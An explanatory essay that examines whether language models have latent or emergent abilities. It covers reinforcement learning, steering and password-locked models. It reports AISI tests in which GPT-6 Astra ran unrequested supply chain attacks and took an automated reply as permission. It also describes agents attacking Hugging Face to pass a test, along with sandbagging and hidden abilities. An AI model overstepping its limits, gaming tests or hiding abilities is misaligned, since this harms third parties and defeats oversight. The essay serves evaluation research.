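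AISI then tested more directly whether a model would stay within its instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results, which AISI published in September. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran it in a simulation with its cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply chain attack, which means it tampered with software that other people rely on. Nobody had requested these attacks, and the software was outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

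These percentages don't measure how likely Astra is to attack something in everyday use. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI began by giving the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The permitted methods had therefore already failed, which might have made an unauthorised one look more attractive. The model may also have behaved differently because it detected signs that the targets were simulated. AISI calls this the main limitation of the test, and says only that it is possible the model would attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

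The comparison between models mixes ability with propensity, because

share of runs with a completed attack = share in which the model tries × share of tries that succeed.

Suppose two models both attempt an attack in 30% of runs. If one succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and the other always succeeds, the first will complete attacks in 6% of runs and the second in 30%. GPT-5.5's score of zero therefore doesn't prove that it kept within its instructions. AISI did find that Astra carried out various unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so skill may not fully explain the difference. But even if the models were equally likely to exceed their instructions, a more able one would do more damage when it did.

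AISI also tried giving clearer instructions, telling Astra that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside those parts. The clearer instructions may well have helped, but they didn't prevent every such attack.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. That would be a useful form of control, but it only works if someone is there to answer and the model waits for the answer and follows it.

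In OpenAI's own tests of realistic browsing and office work, by contrast, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. The two findings are compatible, since propensity depends on the conditions, and a model may behave better than its predecessor in office work but worse in a security test. It is therefore difficult to conclude from a model's behaviour in one kind of work that it is controllable in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns, in its notes on safety testing, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

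### Strategic behaviour without agency

In response to reports of scheming or deceptive models, Tayyar Madabushi and his co-authors argue that a prompt can induce behaviour that looks strategic even though the model has no agency of its own.

This is a good reply to some experiments. If researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then give it an obvious opportunity to deceive someone, its deception is weak evidence of what it would do with an ordinary request. The reply is a reason to expect the behaviour to be less common in normal use than in the experiment, and to that extent it lowers the estimate of the risk.

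The in-context learning explanation is much less reassuring about the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents had ordinary instructions for a security test, and nobody had prompted them to attack another company, Hugging Face. If the context led them to do it, the agents had written much of that context. Saying that they had no intrinsic agency mainly redescribes the attack and does not make it less harmful.

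The agents were trying, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, to get a passing score. We can use this to help predict what they might do next without settling whether they really wanted to pass.

The distinction may still matter for how to reduce the risk. If a harmful plan arises from a particular context, developers may be able to prevent it by giving agents tasks that can be completed, isolating them properly and stopping a run when it goes wrong. Those measures may only delay the problem if the model carries a lasting goal from one context to another. METR's account fits the first, more hopeful case fairly well, since the agents were concerned with the scoring of the test they were taking. But a plan that lasts only a few days can still do plenty of harm.

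### Existential risk without sudden emergence

In the press release, Tayyar Madabushi said the fear is that larger models will solve new problems "that we cannot currently predict". Evidence against sudden emergence is a reasonable answer to people who have this fear, but other arguments for existential risk don't depend on new abilities being unpredictable.

An argument from misuse, for example, assumes only that models will become able to help with some catastrophic act, that somebody will want to commit it, and that safeguards and other defences will fail to stop them. The ability could improve gradually and visibly. AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. A danger that grows predictably is easier to prepare for, but it can still become severe.

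The same is true of an argument about loss of control. It might begin with agents that pursue the goals their users gave them, but by means those users would never have accepted. As people give such agents more access and work, supervision becomes harder and mistakes do more harm. The argument doesn't require a new kind of reasoning to appear suddenly, or the agents to have hidden goals of their own.

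These arguments have large gaps. None of the tests or incidents shows how a model would get from taking over one simulated network to endangering humanity. Defenders can use AI as well. A catastrophe in the physical world might also require materials, equipment and practical skill that a model can't provide, and the laboratory trial showed how much can go wrong even with a model's help. Someone who doubts that language models pose an existential threat could build a serious case on those obstacles, but would need evidence about weapons, defences and institutions. Experiments on how models solve logic puzzles can contribute very little to that case.

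## Whether the findings hold for present models

In August 2024, the University of Bath announced a result and also forecast that larger language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Developers have since released several generations of models against which the forecast can be checked.

The forecast has done badly if complex reasoning means solving hard problems that take many steps. Bonial and colleagues instead require a model to reach the Apply level, at which it must find the relevant generalisation for itself. By that definition, the evidence on the forecast is mixed and much harder to interpret.

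### What the study could not have detected

Lu and colleagues found no emergent reasoning in models of up to 175 billion parameters, but this doesn't rule out a threshold above that size. Such thresholds were already known to exist, because PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, had succeeded on a word-meaning test that GPT-3 had failed. PaLM had examples in its prompt, so Lu and colleagues could attribute its success to in-context learning, but they could not have predicted it from the models they tested.

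Training methods have changed even more than model size. None of the 18 models had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model receives problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding exercises. The model writes a long chain of reasoning and then an answer, usually many times for each problem. The program marks each answer right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model trained this way, later in 2024.

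The study's four test conditions don't clearly cover a model that writes out its working before it answers. The prompt may contain only a question, but by the time the model answers, its context also includes hundreds or thousands of words of its own working. Nobody has given it worked examples, but it isn't answering directly from the instruction either.

The study also tested no hazardous tasks, so newer results about reasoning affect the safety question only indirectly.

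### The survey's objection

Berti and colleagues credit the study with "valuable insights at the time" but question whether it is still relevant given more recent models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on the school maths problems in GSM8K and 93.7% on a coding test. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, better than human experts.

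These scores are good evidence against the forecast, but they don't refute the study's main finding, that base models fail at most of the tasks without examples. The models that Berti and colleagues list all had extensive further training after the base stage, and under Lu and colleagues' account, such models can succeed without examples. To overturn the finding, someone would have to repeat the experiment on the base versions of newer models, which companies seldom release for their best systems.

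The survey also describes some evidence that supports the study's conclusion. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed public leaderboard results for two sets of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. Models with further training differed significantly from base models, but instruction-tuned models did not differ significantly from those trained with reinforcement learning. This is roughly what one would expect if both kinds of training mainly make existing skills easier to use. However, an average over so many models could easily hide large gains in the few best ones.

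The scores Berti and colleagues cite have quickly become outdated, as they warned. Models' behavior in 2026 is a better check on the forecast.

### Open problems, long tasks and research

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 open mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI. In September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them within a fixed budget.

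Astra solved only two of the 68 problems (3%), so nobody could rely on it to settle an open question in mathematics. But the forecast was that models were unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills at all, and most people with a mathematics degree would solve none of these problems. Astra could not have remembered the solutions unless someone had published them without Epoch's staff noticing. It could have combined known techniques, which Bonial and colleagues would probably call extrapolation. But mathematicians spend much of their time doing the same thing, and people usually call that reasoning.

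METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In January 2026 METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which is about 61 times as long. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%, but GPT-5's horizon would still be about 49 times GPT-4's after the full reduction. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, above which METR considers measurements unreliable with its present tasks.

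A long time horizon is weaker evidence of complex reasoning than it may seem. Some jobs take a person all day because they are tedious, and a model fails half the tasks that are as long as its horizon. METR also tests models as agents with tools, which Bonial and colleagues leave out of their account. But many hours of work are hard to finish without planning, noticing mistakes and changing course, and the 2024 forecast made no exception for agents.

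*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gives the Bath researchers more support. The study gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. Repeating one of the case studies with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

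Because the work was unpublished, the agents could not have memorised the answers, so this is a cleaner test than most. Much of the engineering in such a project follows procedures that are described many times in training data. Deciding what would really answer a new question is closer to what Bonial and colleagues mean by Apply. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and researchers may judge harshly when someone else answers their own question. Still, the study is a good reason not to conclude from long time horizons that models can do research by themselves.

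Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the forecast, since the games come without instructions and Astra solved nearly all of them in its better harness. Overall, the forecast looks wrong if "complex reasoning" has its ordinary meaning. The University of Bath could reply that it was writing about growth in model size, and that much of the improvement came from a new kind of training. But people who read its assurances about safety in 2024 would reasonably have taken them to cover the models that companies were about to build.

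### Why high scores may not settle the matter

Bonial and colleagues don't dispute that scores have risen, but reply that a high score may reflect training priors. A model trained on an enormous amount of mathematics and code will have relevant priors for almost any exam people set, so it may pass without being able to handle an unfamiliar case.

They recommend testing this by altering a familiar task so that the usual answer is wrong. If a model's score then drops sharply, it was probably relying on priors that no longer applied.

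Bonial and colleagues extend their account to newer models that write out their reasoning, by letting a model's priors include those shaped by further training. This makes the account harder to test. If reinforcement learning taught a model a general habit of checking its own work, that habit would also count as a prior, and it might help with almost any task.

Independent research supports the idea that reinforcement learning adds less than it seems to. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) cite research which found that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at reaching answers its base model could already sometimes produce. On that view, a reasoning model still has its base model's limits, much as Bigoulaeva and colleagues argued for instruction tuning. But if reinforcement learning only brings out existing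 abilities, then the base models already had abilities that hardly anyone had seen them use, which is a problem for the claim that models have no hidden abilities.

### Faux pas, from 2023 to 2026

One of the two tests Bonial and colleagues rely on is about social blunders. In their example, a party guest tells the host that they don't like apple pie, unaware that the host has made one for dessert. To recognize the blunder, a reader has to track what the guest doesn't know and imagine how the host will feel. Psychologists call this kind of thinking theory of mind.

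In 2023, Shapira and colleagues gave language models a version of a children's faux pas test. Bonial and colleagues report that the best models, two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, scored 0.4, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82.

Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, describe the same study but give much higher figures, 73% for GPT-3.5 and 74% for GPT-4. The two accounts probably use different scoring methods. The higher figures cover the four questions after each story, while the lower one seems to count a story only if the model gets everything right. If a model had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all four right in about 30% of stories (0.74⁴). So 74% and a score below 0.4 could describe much the same performance.

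Other results for GPT-4 also vary. According to Holl-Etten and colleagues, Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 scored about 60% on the children's test, while people scored about 90%. It often recognised that a remark might offend but failed to work out whether the speaker knew that.

Holl-Etten and colleagues gave GPT-4 a harder version for adults in November 2023. In one story, Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her and tells her friend Sarah to keep it secret. Sarah spills coffee on a new dress and tells Helen that she was going to wear it to Helen's party. The model had to identify the awkward remark, explain it, say whether Sarah had remembered that the party was a surprise, and describe how Helen felt. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy. The researchers worded their prompts carefully because the models had tended to list several possible answers in early trials,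 but GPT-4 still used words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its responses.

The same model can therefore look far worse than people or nearly as good, depending on the version of the test, the prompt and the scoring. This makes 0.4 weak evidence for a claim about language models in general, even in 2023.

The more recent *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task, including 127 multiple-choice questions about faux pas. These questions belong to a group of tasks about non-literal language. Most of the models' scores on that group fell between 80% and 95%, so a score of 0.4 no longer describes what good models can do.

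However, the format makes high scores easier to get. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and recognising the right explanation is easier than producing one. GPT-5.1 also wrote many of the questions, starting from human examples, and although people checked them, the stories may suit models like GPT-5.1. But Tong and colleagues told the models to answer without any reasoning, which could have lowered the scores of models that benefit most from it.

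The results are also very uneven. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on a task testing whether a model understands that people may not know about things they haven't seen. Children usually master this well before they understand hidden emotions. On tasks about what another person can see, the median score was about 20%, slightly worse than guessing, although people agreed on nearly all the answers.

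This pattern fits Bonial and colleagues' argument that when a model passes one social test and fails another, the two tests activate different priors, and no single, stable theory of mind lies behind the answers. Novels and advice columns contain a great deal about hidden feelings and awkward remarks, but few writers mention that someone with their back to a table can't see what is on it.

### Arithmetic in base 9 and altered stories

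The other test uses what Bonial and colleagues call counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with changed rules. Base 9 arithmetic, for example, uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 26 = 71. In base 9, the units add up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. The next column is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the answer is 72. A model that has learned to produce ordinary sums without grasping how carrying works will tend to answer 71.

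Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the largest models then available on this and other altered tasks. Bonial and colleagues report that performance clearly dropped but stayed above chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied on behaviour that suited the usual version of each task and didn't transfer to the altered one.

Researchers have continued to build tests of this kind. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a test set that pairs base-10 sums with sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. But evidence on how the models of 2026 handle base 9 is scarce. Long reasoning ought to help with this task, because a model that works through the columns one by one doesn't need to have seen many similar sums. If newer models do well, the drop in the earlier results may have come largely from answering without working through the steps.

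There is better evidence about altered stories. The standard Sally–Anne test involves a character who puts something in a container and leaves. Someone else moves it, and the question is where the first character will look on returning. The right answer is the original container, because that character doesn't know about the move. In 2023, a researcher showed that small changes to such stories made GPT-3 fail. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles, so that newer models could not pass by remembering the published ones. There were seven alterations, each with two questions. These are the points the models scored:

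| Model | Five of the alterations (out of 10) | First hard alteration (out of 2) | Second hard alteration (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The models handled most of the changes well, and Claude did better with its reasoning switched on. But they all scored zero on the second hard alteration. In one of its two stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude reasoned that this was a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. Presumably the flower is now in plain view on the suitcase, so Adu would see it immediately.

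De Haan and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' inability to picture the scene. That may be part of it, but Claude's reasoning is also a very good example of what Bonial and colleagues describe, because the story looked like a famous test and Claude gave that test's answer.

De Haan and colleagues think reasoning models have become more reliable at finding solutions that were already within reach, rather than developing a fundamentally new kind of theory of mind. Their experiment used only fourteen altered questions, and the graders had to judge the models' explanations as well as their answers.

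Games avoid some of the problems with stories because a player has to act on a guess about someone else. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used two games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In one, the player is an employee who decides 150 times whether to work or shirk. A computerised employer decides whether to inspect, and it anticipates what the employee will expect. GPT-5's results did not differ significantly from those of 67 people.

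The other game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication. When models played, the researchers replaced the move names with the letters J, Q and Z, because models have biases about the usual words. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit its opponent, and did better than the human players.

The first game also shows how much a prompt can matter. When Sohail and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, level with people's. The prompt included no strategy for beating this employer.

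Some newer tests use the word "counterfactual" for questions about what would have happened if events had gone differently. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that frontier models still have difficulty with its open-ended questions of this kind. This weakness differs from failing to add in base 9, because the questions don't change the rules of a task the model already knows.

### The authors' own falsifier

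Bonial and colleagues accept that their account would be incomplete if a model maintained Apply-level performance on prompts altered to explicitly rule out training priors. None of these results clearly meets that condition. The faux pas questions in *CogToM* follow a familiar pattern. Using new letters for the moves in rock-paper-scissors leaves its structure unchanged, and the training data must contain plenty about the game. De Haan and colleagues came closest by writing new stories in which the usual answer would be wrong, but every model failed on one kind of alteration. A model that proves an open problem can't have memorised that proof, but it could still have relied on other material from its training.

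Bonial and colleagues expect that renaming the characters or making other minor edits to a faux pas story will change a model's answer. The results do count against this expectation, because the newer models withstood most of the alterations that de Haan and colleagues tried, even though those were designed to mislead. So the failures that Bonial and colleagues cite from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to how often present models fail, although the same sort of failure still happens.

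Probably no test could fully meet the condition for falsifying the account either, since nobody can yet measure which priors a task needs. People also rely on what they have learned, and nobody expects a mathematician to prove a theorem without using anything learned at university. Because the account is compatible with nearly any success by a model, it is a weak basis for predicting what a model won't be able to do.

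### When the priors are broad

Even if Bonial and colleagues are right that every present model can only extrapolate from its priors, the safety this provides depends on what those priors cover, and developers keep adding to them. Customers want models that can write software, analyse chemical data and manage long projects, so companies train models for those tasks. Many of the same skills would help someone misuse a model.

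Failing children's tests also doesn't limit what a model can do elsewhere. Bonial and colleagues point out that models can fail simple tasks that children solve while succeeding at ones that look harder. So a model may lose track of what Adu can see and still be able to take over a network, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulation. Most burglars open locks using methods that other people invented, and a model with broad enough priors would know far more of those methods than any burglar.

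## What a latent ability is and how one can be tested for

Lu and colleagues wrote in their preprint that language models completely lack latent hazardous abilities. Testing this claim requires knowing what "latent" means, and people in the dispute use the word in at least three ways.

People often use "latent ability" to mean an untapped ability, one that a model has but that nobody has prompted it to use yet. For example, a model might be able to write a sonnet in Latin even though nobody has asked it for one.

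"Latent" can also mean hidden from a particular evaluator. A company might train a model to do badly whenever an auditor tests it. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. A model might also underperform in a test of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging. An ability can therefore be hidden from an auditor but not from the engineer who hid it, who knows how to bring it out.

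In discussions of AI escaping human control, "latent ability" tends to mean an ability that a model is likely to use without being asked. The term then describes the model's propensity as well as its ability.

The in-context learning explanation is mainly relevant to spontaneous abilities. If a model needs a suitable context to select its training priors, it is unlikely to use an ability when nothing in the context calls for it. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so for agents, because they write much of their own context.

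The explanation allows for untapped abilities and even gives a reason to expect them, because according to it the right context brings out abilities a model otherwise doesn't show. The Bath and Darmstadt tasks were harmless, but the base models' ability to do many of them was latent in this sense until somebody gave the models examples. The explanation doesn't rule out hidden abilities either, because what an evaluator knows about a model doesn't depend on how the model works.

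The preprint can be read charitably as denying only spontaneous abilities, but "latent" probably has a broader sense, perhaps one that does not separate the three meanings. The sentence in *Linkpost* says that models lack latent hazardous abilities "in addition to being controllable by the user". If "latent" meant only "likely to appear unprompted", the two halves of that sentence would mean nearly the same thing.

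### Latent and absent abilities

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish latent abilities, which prompting or steering can elicit, from absent ones, which a model needs explicit training to acquire. They count an ability as present only if the model's average performance stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording.

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text, and leaves its weights alone. Balasubramanian and colleagues take the change from one model and apply it to another:

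1. They give the same questions to two versions of a source model, one that shows the ability and one that doesn't. The versions may differ only in their prompts. The average difference between their activations is a direction, v.
2. They find a linear transformation that relates the source model's activations to those of the target model, and use it to convert v.
3. While the target model answers a question, they replace the activations h in each layer with h/‖h‖ + αv/‖v‖, where α sets the strength of the change, and then rescale the result to the original length of h.

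On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised the score of Qwen1.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, from 8.0% to 20.1% without a prompt to reason step by step. The instruction-tuned version scored 18.2% even with such a prompt. In another test, a direction from a 4-billion-parameter model raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter base model from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% scored by the larger model's post-trained version.

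A single direction per layer can't contain the solutions to all the problems in the test, and the gains were larger when the target model already had more of the ability from pretraining. Both facts suggest that much of the ability was already in the model, rather than supplied by the direction as a dictionary would supply it in a translation test. The method still takes some skill to use, since the team had to search for the settings that worked best.

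A model might fail with every known prompt but write good programs after training on a single worked example. Strictly applied, Balasubramanian and colleagues' definition counts that ability as absent rather than latent, but one example can't teach a model to program. It seems better to treat the distinction as a matter of degree. The less information an intervention gives a model, relative to what the model can then do, the stronger the evidence that the model already had the ability.

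### One success in a thousand attempts

A model may also have an ability that rarely shows, because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt. It fails on any one attempt with probability 1 − p, and on all of k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So the probability of at least one success is

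1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p = 0.001, the chances are as follows:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 128 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Such a model could still help someone who can make a thousand attempts and recognise the right answer. Recognising it is easy when the task is to break into a program, because the attack either works or doesn't. It is much harder when the model proposes a thousand recipes for a chemical and somebody has to try them in a laboratory. Failed attempts can also cause problems for that person, for instance if each one sets off an alarm.

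The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from failures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use the rule of thumb that if a model fails all n attempts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for p is about 3/n. After 128 failures, the limit is about 0.023. A model with p = 0.001 would fail all 128 attempts about 88% of the time and so appear harmless, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts would more likely than not succeed. To lower the limit to 0.001, the tester would need about 3,000 straight failures on that one task.

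An average over many tasks can hide this problem. Imagine two models that both get 10% on a test. One has a 10% chance of solving each question, so it would solve about 65% of them at least once in ten attempts. The other always solves the same tenth of the questions and never solves the rest, so extra attempts would not help.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or sharpen them?

Researchers have had models attempt the same problems many times to investigate whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using the ones it has. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

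Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

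Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and that training made it more frequent. As evidence, they show that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, although they checked only two problems. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, improved results at every number of attempts, so some kinds of training do seem to add abilities that a model lacked.

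Like Lu and colleagues in some of their tests, Yue and colleagues gave base models no worked examples in their mathematics experiments. The models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but with enough attempts they solved hard problems. A low average score without examples is therefore poor evidence that a base model lacks an ability. The result doesn't overturn Lu and colleagues' findings, because the models were newer and the tasks were different. Repeated attempts would also reveal little about whether a model can solve the five-book puzzle, because twenty random guesses would include the right book about 99% of the time.

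Guessing is a problem in mathematics too. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition and one of the tests in this dispute, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who picked numbers at random would have p = 0.001 and a 63% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 1,000 attempts. A language model can presumably rule out many of the numbers without solving the problem.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The difference was less apparent on two easier tests, since the base model could solve the problems within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement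 on a test with many physics questions.

They also explain how rewarding right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. Then 18% of all attempts reach the right answer through correct reasoning and 8% reach it through flawed reasoning, so about 69% of the rewarded attempts contain correct reasoning. Training on the rewarded attempts makes correct reasoning more common.

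Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, because there was too much for people to read, and checked some of its judgements by hand. Yue and colleagues had read some of the reasoning themselves. Of the six clear cases among the hardest AIME problems that the base model answered correctly, five included at least one correct line of reasoning. Six cases are too few to establish how much of the base models' success was luck, but they show that some of it came from correct reasoning.

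Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can create a new ability by making a model better at the separate steps of a task. If a task has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. These figures assume that success at one step doesn't affect the others.

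They tested this with invented systems of algebra. In one, the model combines two groups of letters by treating A as 0, B as 1, up to Z as 25, and adding the letters in each position, starting again at A after Z. For example, A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The models trained only on single operations and then had to carry out two to five in a row. Before training, a model had failed all 128 attempts at some of these longer problems. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those problems in at least one of eight attempts.

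Wang and colleagues call these new abilities because they define a model as lacking an ability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. But whether a model ever succeeds can depend on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would have about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Two researchers could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether training had created an ability or made an existing one reliable.

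*KARL* (2026), a study of agents, reports that reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve problems it had previously failed in all 16 attempts, and counts this as direct evidence of expanded ability. This evidence is weak, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 44% chance of failing all 16. The trained agent also beat the base model's best performance when both made many attempts in parallel, which is more persuasive.

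### What the model needs before training

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models knew at the start. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled this by training a small model from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning didn't improve pass@128 on problems of that length, because the model could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. It improved pass@128 on longer problems when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's "edge of competence".

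They also varied how often a second kind of story appeared in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve hard problems set in such stories when they made up 1% of the data, but not when they made up 0.1% or none. This fits Bonial and colleagues' view that a model needs relevant priors, but it also shows that a small amount of relevant material may be enough. If the same is true of dangerous subjects, which this experiment didn't test, removing most of the relevant text from a model's pretraining data might not stop later training from developing a dangerous ability.

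Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine the steps of a task when it can already do each one. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that had been taught two functions, f and g, separately learned to compute f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped models solve chains of algebra problems with three to five parts only if they had already seen chains of two. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both.

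Qu's explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces. A model that never writes a complete solution during training gets no reward to learn from, however good it is at each step. In Qu's experiments with three small models, a modest amount of training on complete solutions was enough to get reinforcement learning started.

This suggests an intermediate case between latent and absent, in which a model can carry out every step but can't yet put them together. Testers can look for it by giving the model the correct result of each step before asking for the next. A model that could do each step of a computer attack, but never the whole attack, would deserve closer attention than one that failed at every step, because a little more training might enable it to complete the attack.

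Neither side of the dispute supports the claim that models have no latent abilities. Sharpening requires abilities that the base model already had, and if reinforcement learning instead creates new ones, a test of today's model may not cover what it can do after further training. Training can also narrow what a model does, so testing only the trained model could miss abilities that remain in the base model. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) warns that even an improved pass@k doesn't show that training preserved everything the starting model could do.

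### Password-locked models

Nobody knows in advance which latent abilities an ordinary model has. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore deliberately hid abilities in models, then tested whether they could recover them without using what they knew about them.

Researchers first trained a capable model to do a task well. They also trained a much weaker model to imitate it, so that the weaker one would make a real attempt but usually fail. Then they trained a copy of the capable model on both sets of answers, teaching it to give the good answer when a password appeared before and after the question and the weak model's answer otherwise. This copy could do the task but did it badly for anyone who didn't know the password.

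The team then trained the locked model on demonstrations of the task, still without the password, and measured how much of its hidden performance returned. These were the four main tasks:

| Task | Number of problems | Effect of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | One was often enough to recover most of the performance |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | One was often enough to recover most of the performance |
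| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Quick improvement, but a large gap remained |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred recovered most of the performance |

Training on a single demonstration can't teach a model to write programs or do mathematics in general, so it must have brought out abilities the model already had.

The multiple-choice test probably needed more demonstrations because a single letter, such as C, contains little information about the kind of answer to give and is easy to memorise. A worked program contains much more. The gap in explaining errors seems to have come from the demonstrations, because the model's hidden performance was better than it could achieve by imitating the reference explanations. When the team used the capable model's answers as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to its full performance.

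Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked others. Training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the rest, often even when the team had locked each area with a different password. But training the model in an area that had never been locked didn't work well. To find a hidden ability, a tester may therefore need demonstrations from at least part of the area it covers.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its hidden level, however many demonstrations it received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's test for dangerous abilities in Claude 3, which trained the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the newer model could do more than the older one, the test might not have shown it.

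The team also tried using reinforcement learning to recover the abilities without any good demonstrations. In one method, the locked model wrote 640 answers, a scoring procedure picked the best 64, and the model trained on those before writing the next batch. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors, if the locked model's visible answers started out good enough.

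Reinforcement learning worked less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one. Correct answers were so rare that there was hardly anything to reward, which is the difficulty Qu describes. When the team locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning couldn't recover the ability at all. This kind of training can therefore fail to reveal an ability that a model has, because the model shows too little of it for the training to build on.

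These results are encouraging for testers who have good demonstrations, but real hidden abilities may be harder to find. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models specifically to be good at the hidden task, so the ability was probably easy to bring out. In real models, an ability may also be hidden by something more complicated than a password. When the team locked small models during their original training instead of afterwards, unlocking them took two to four times as much data.

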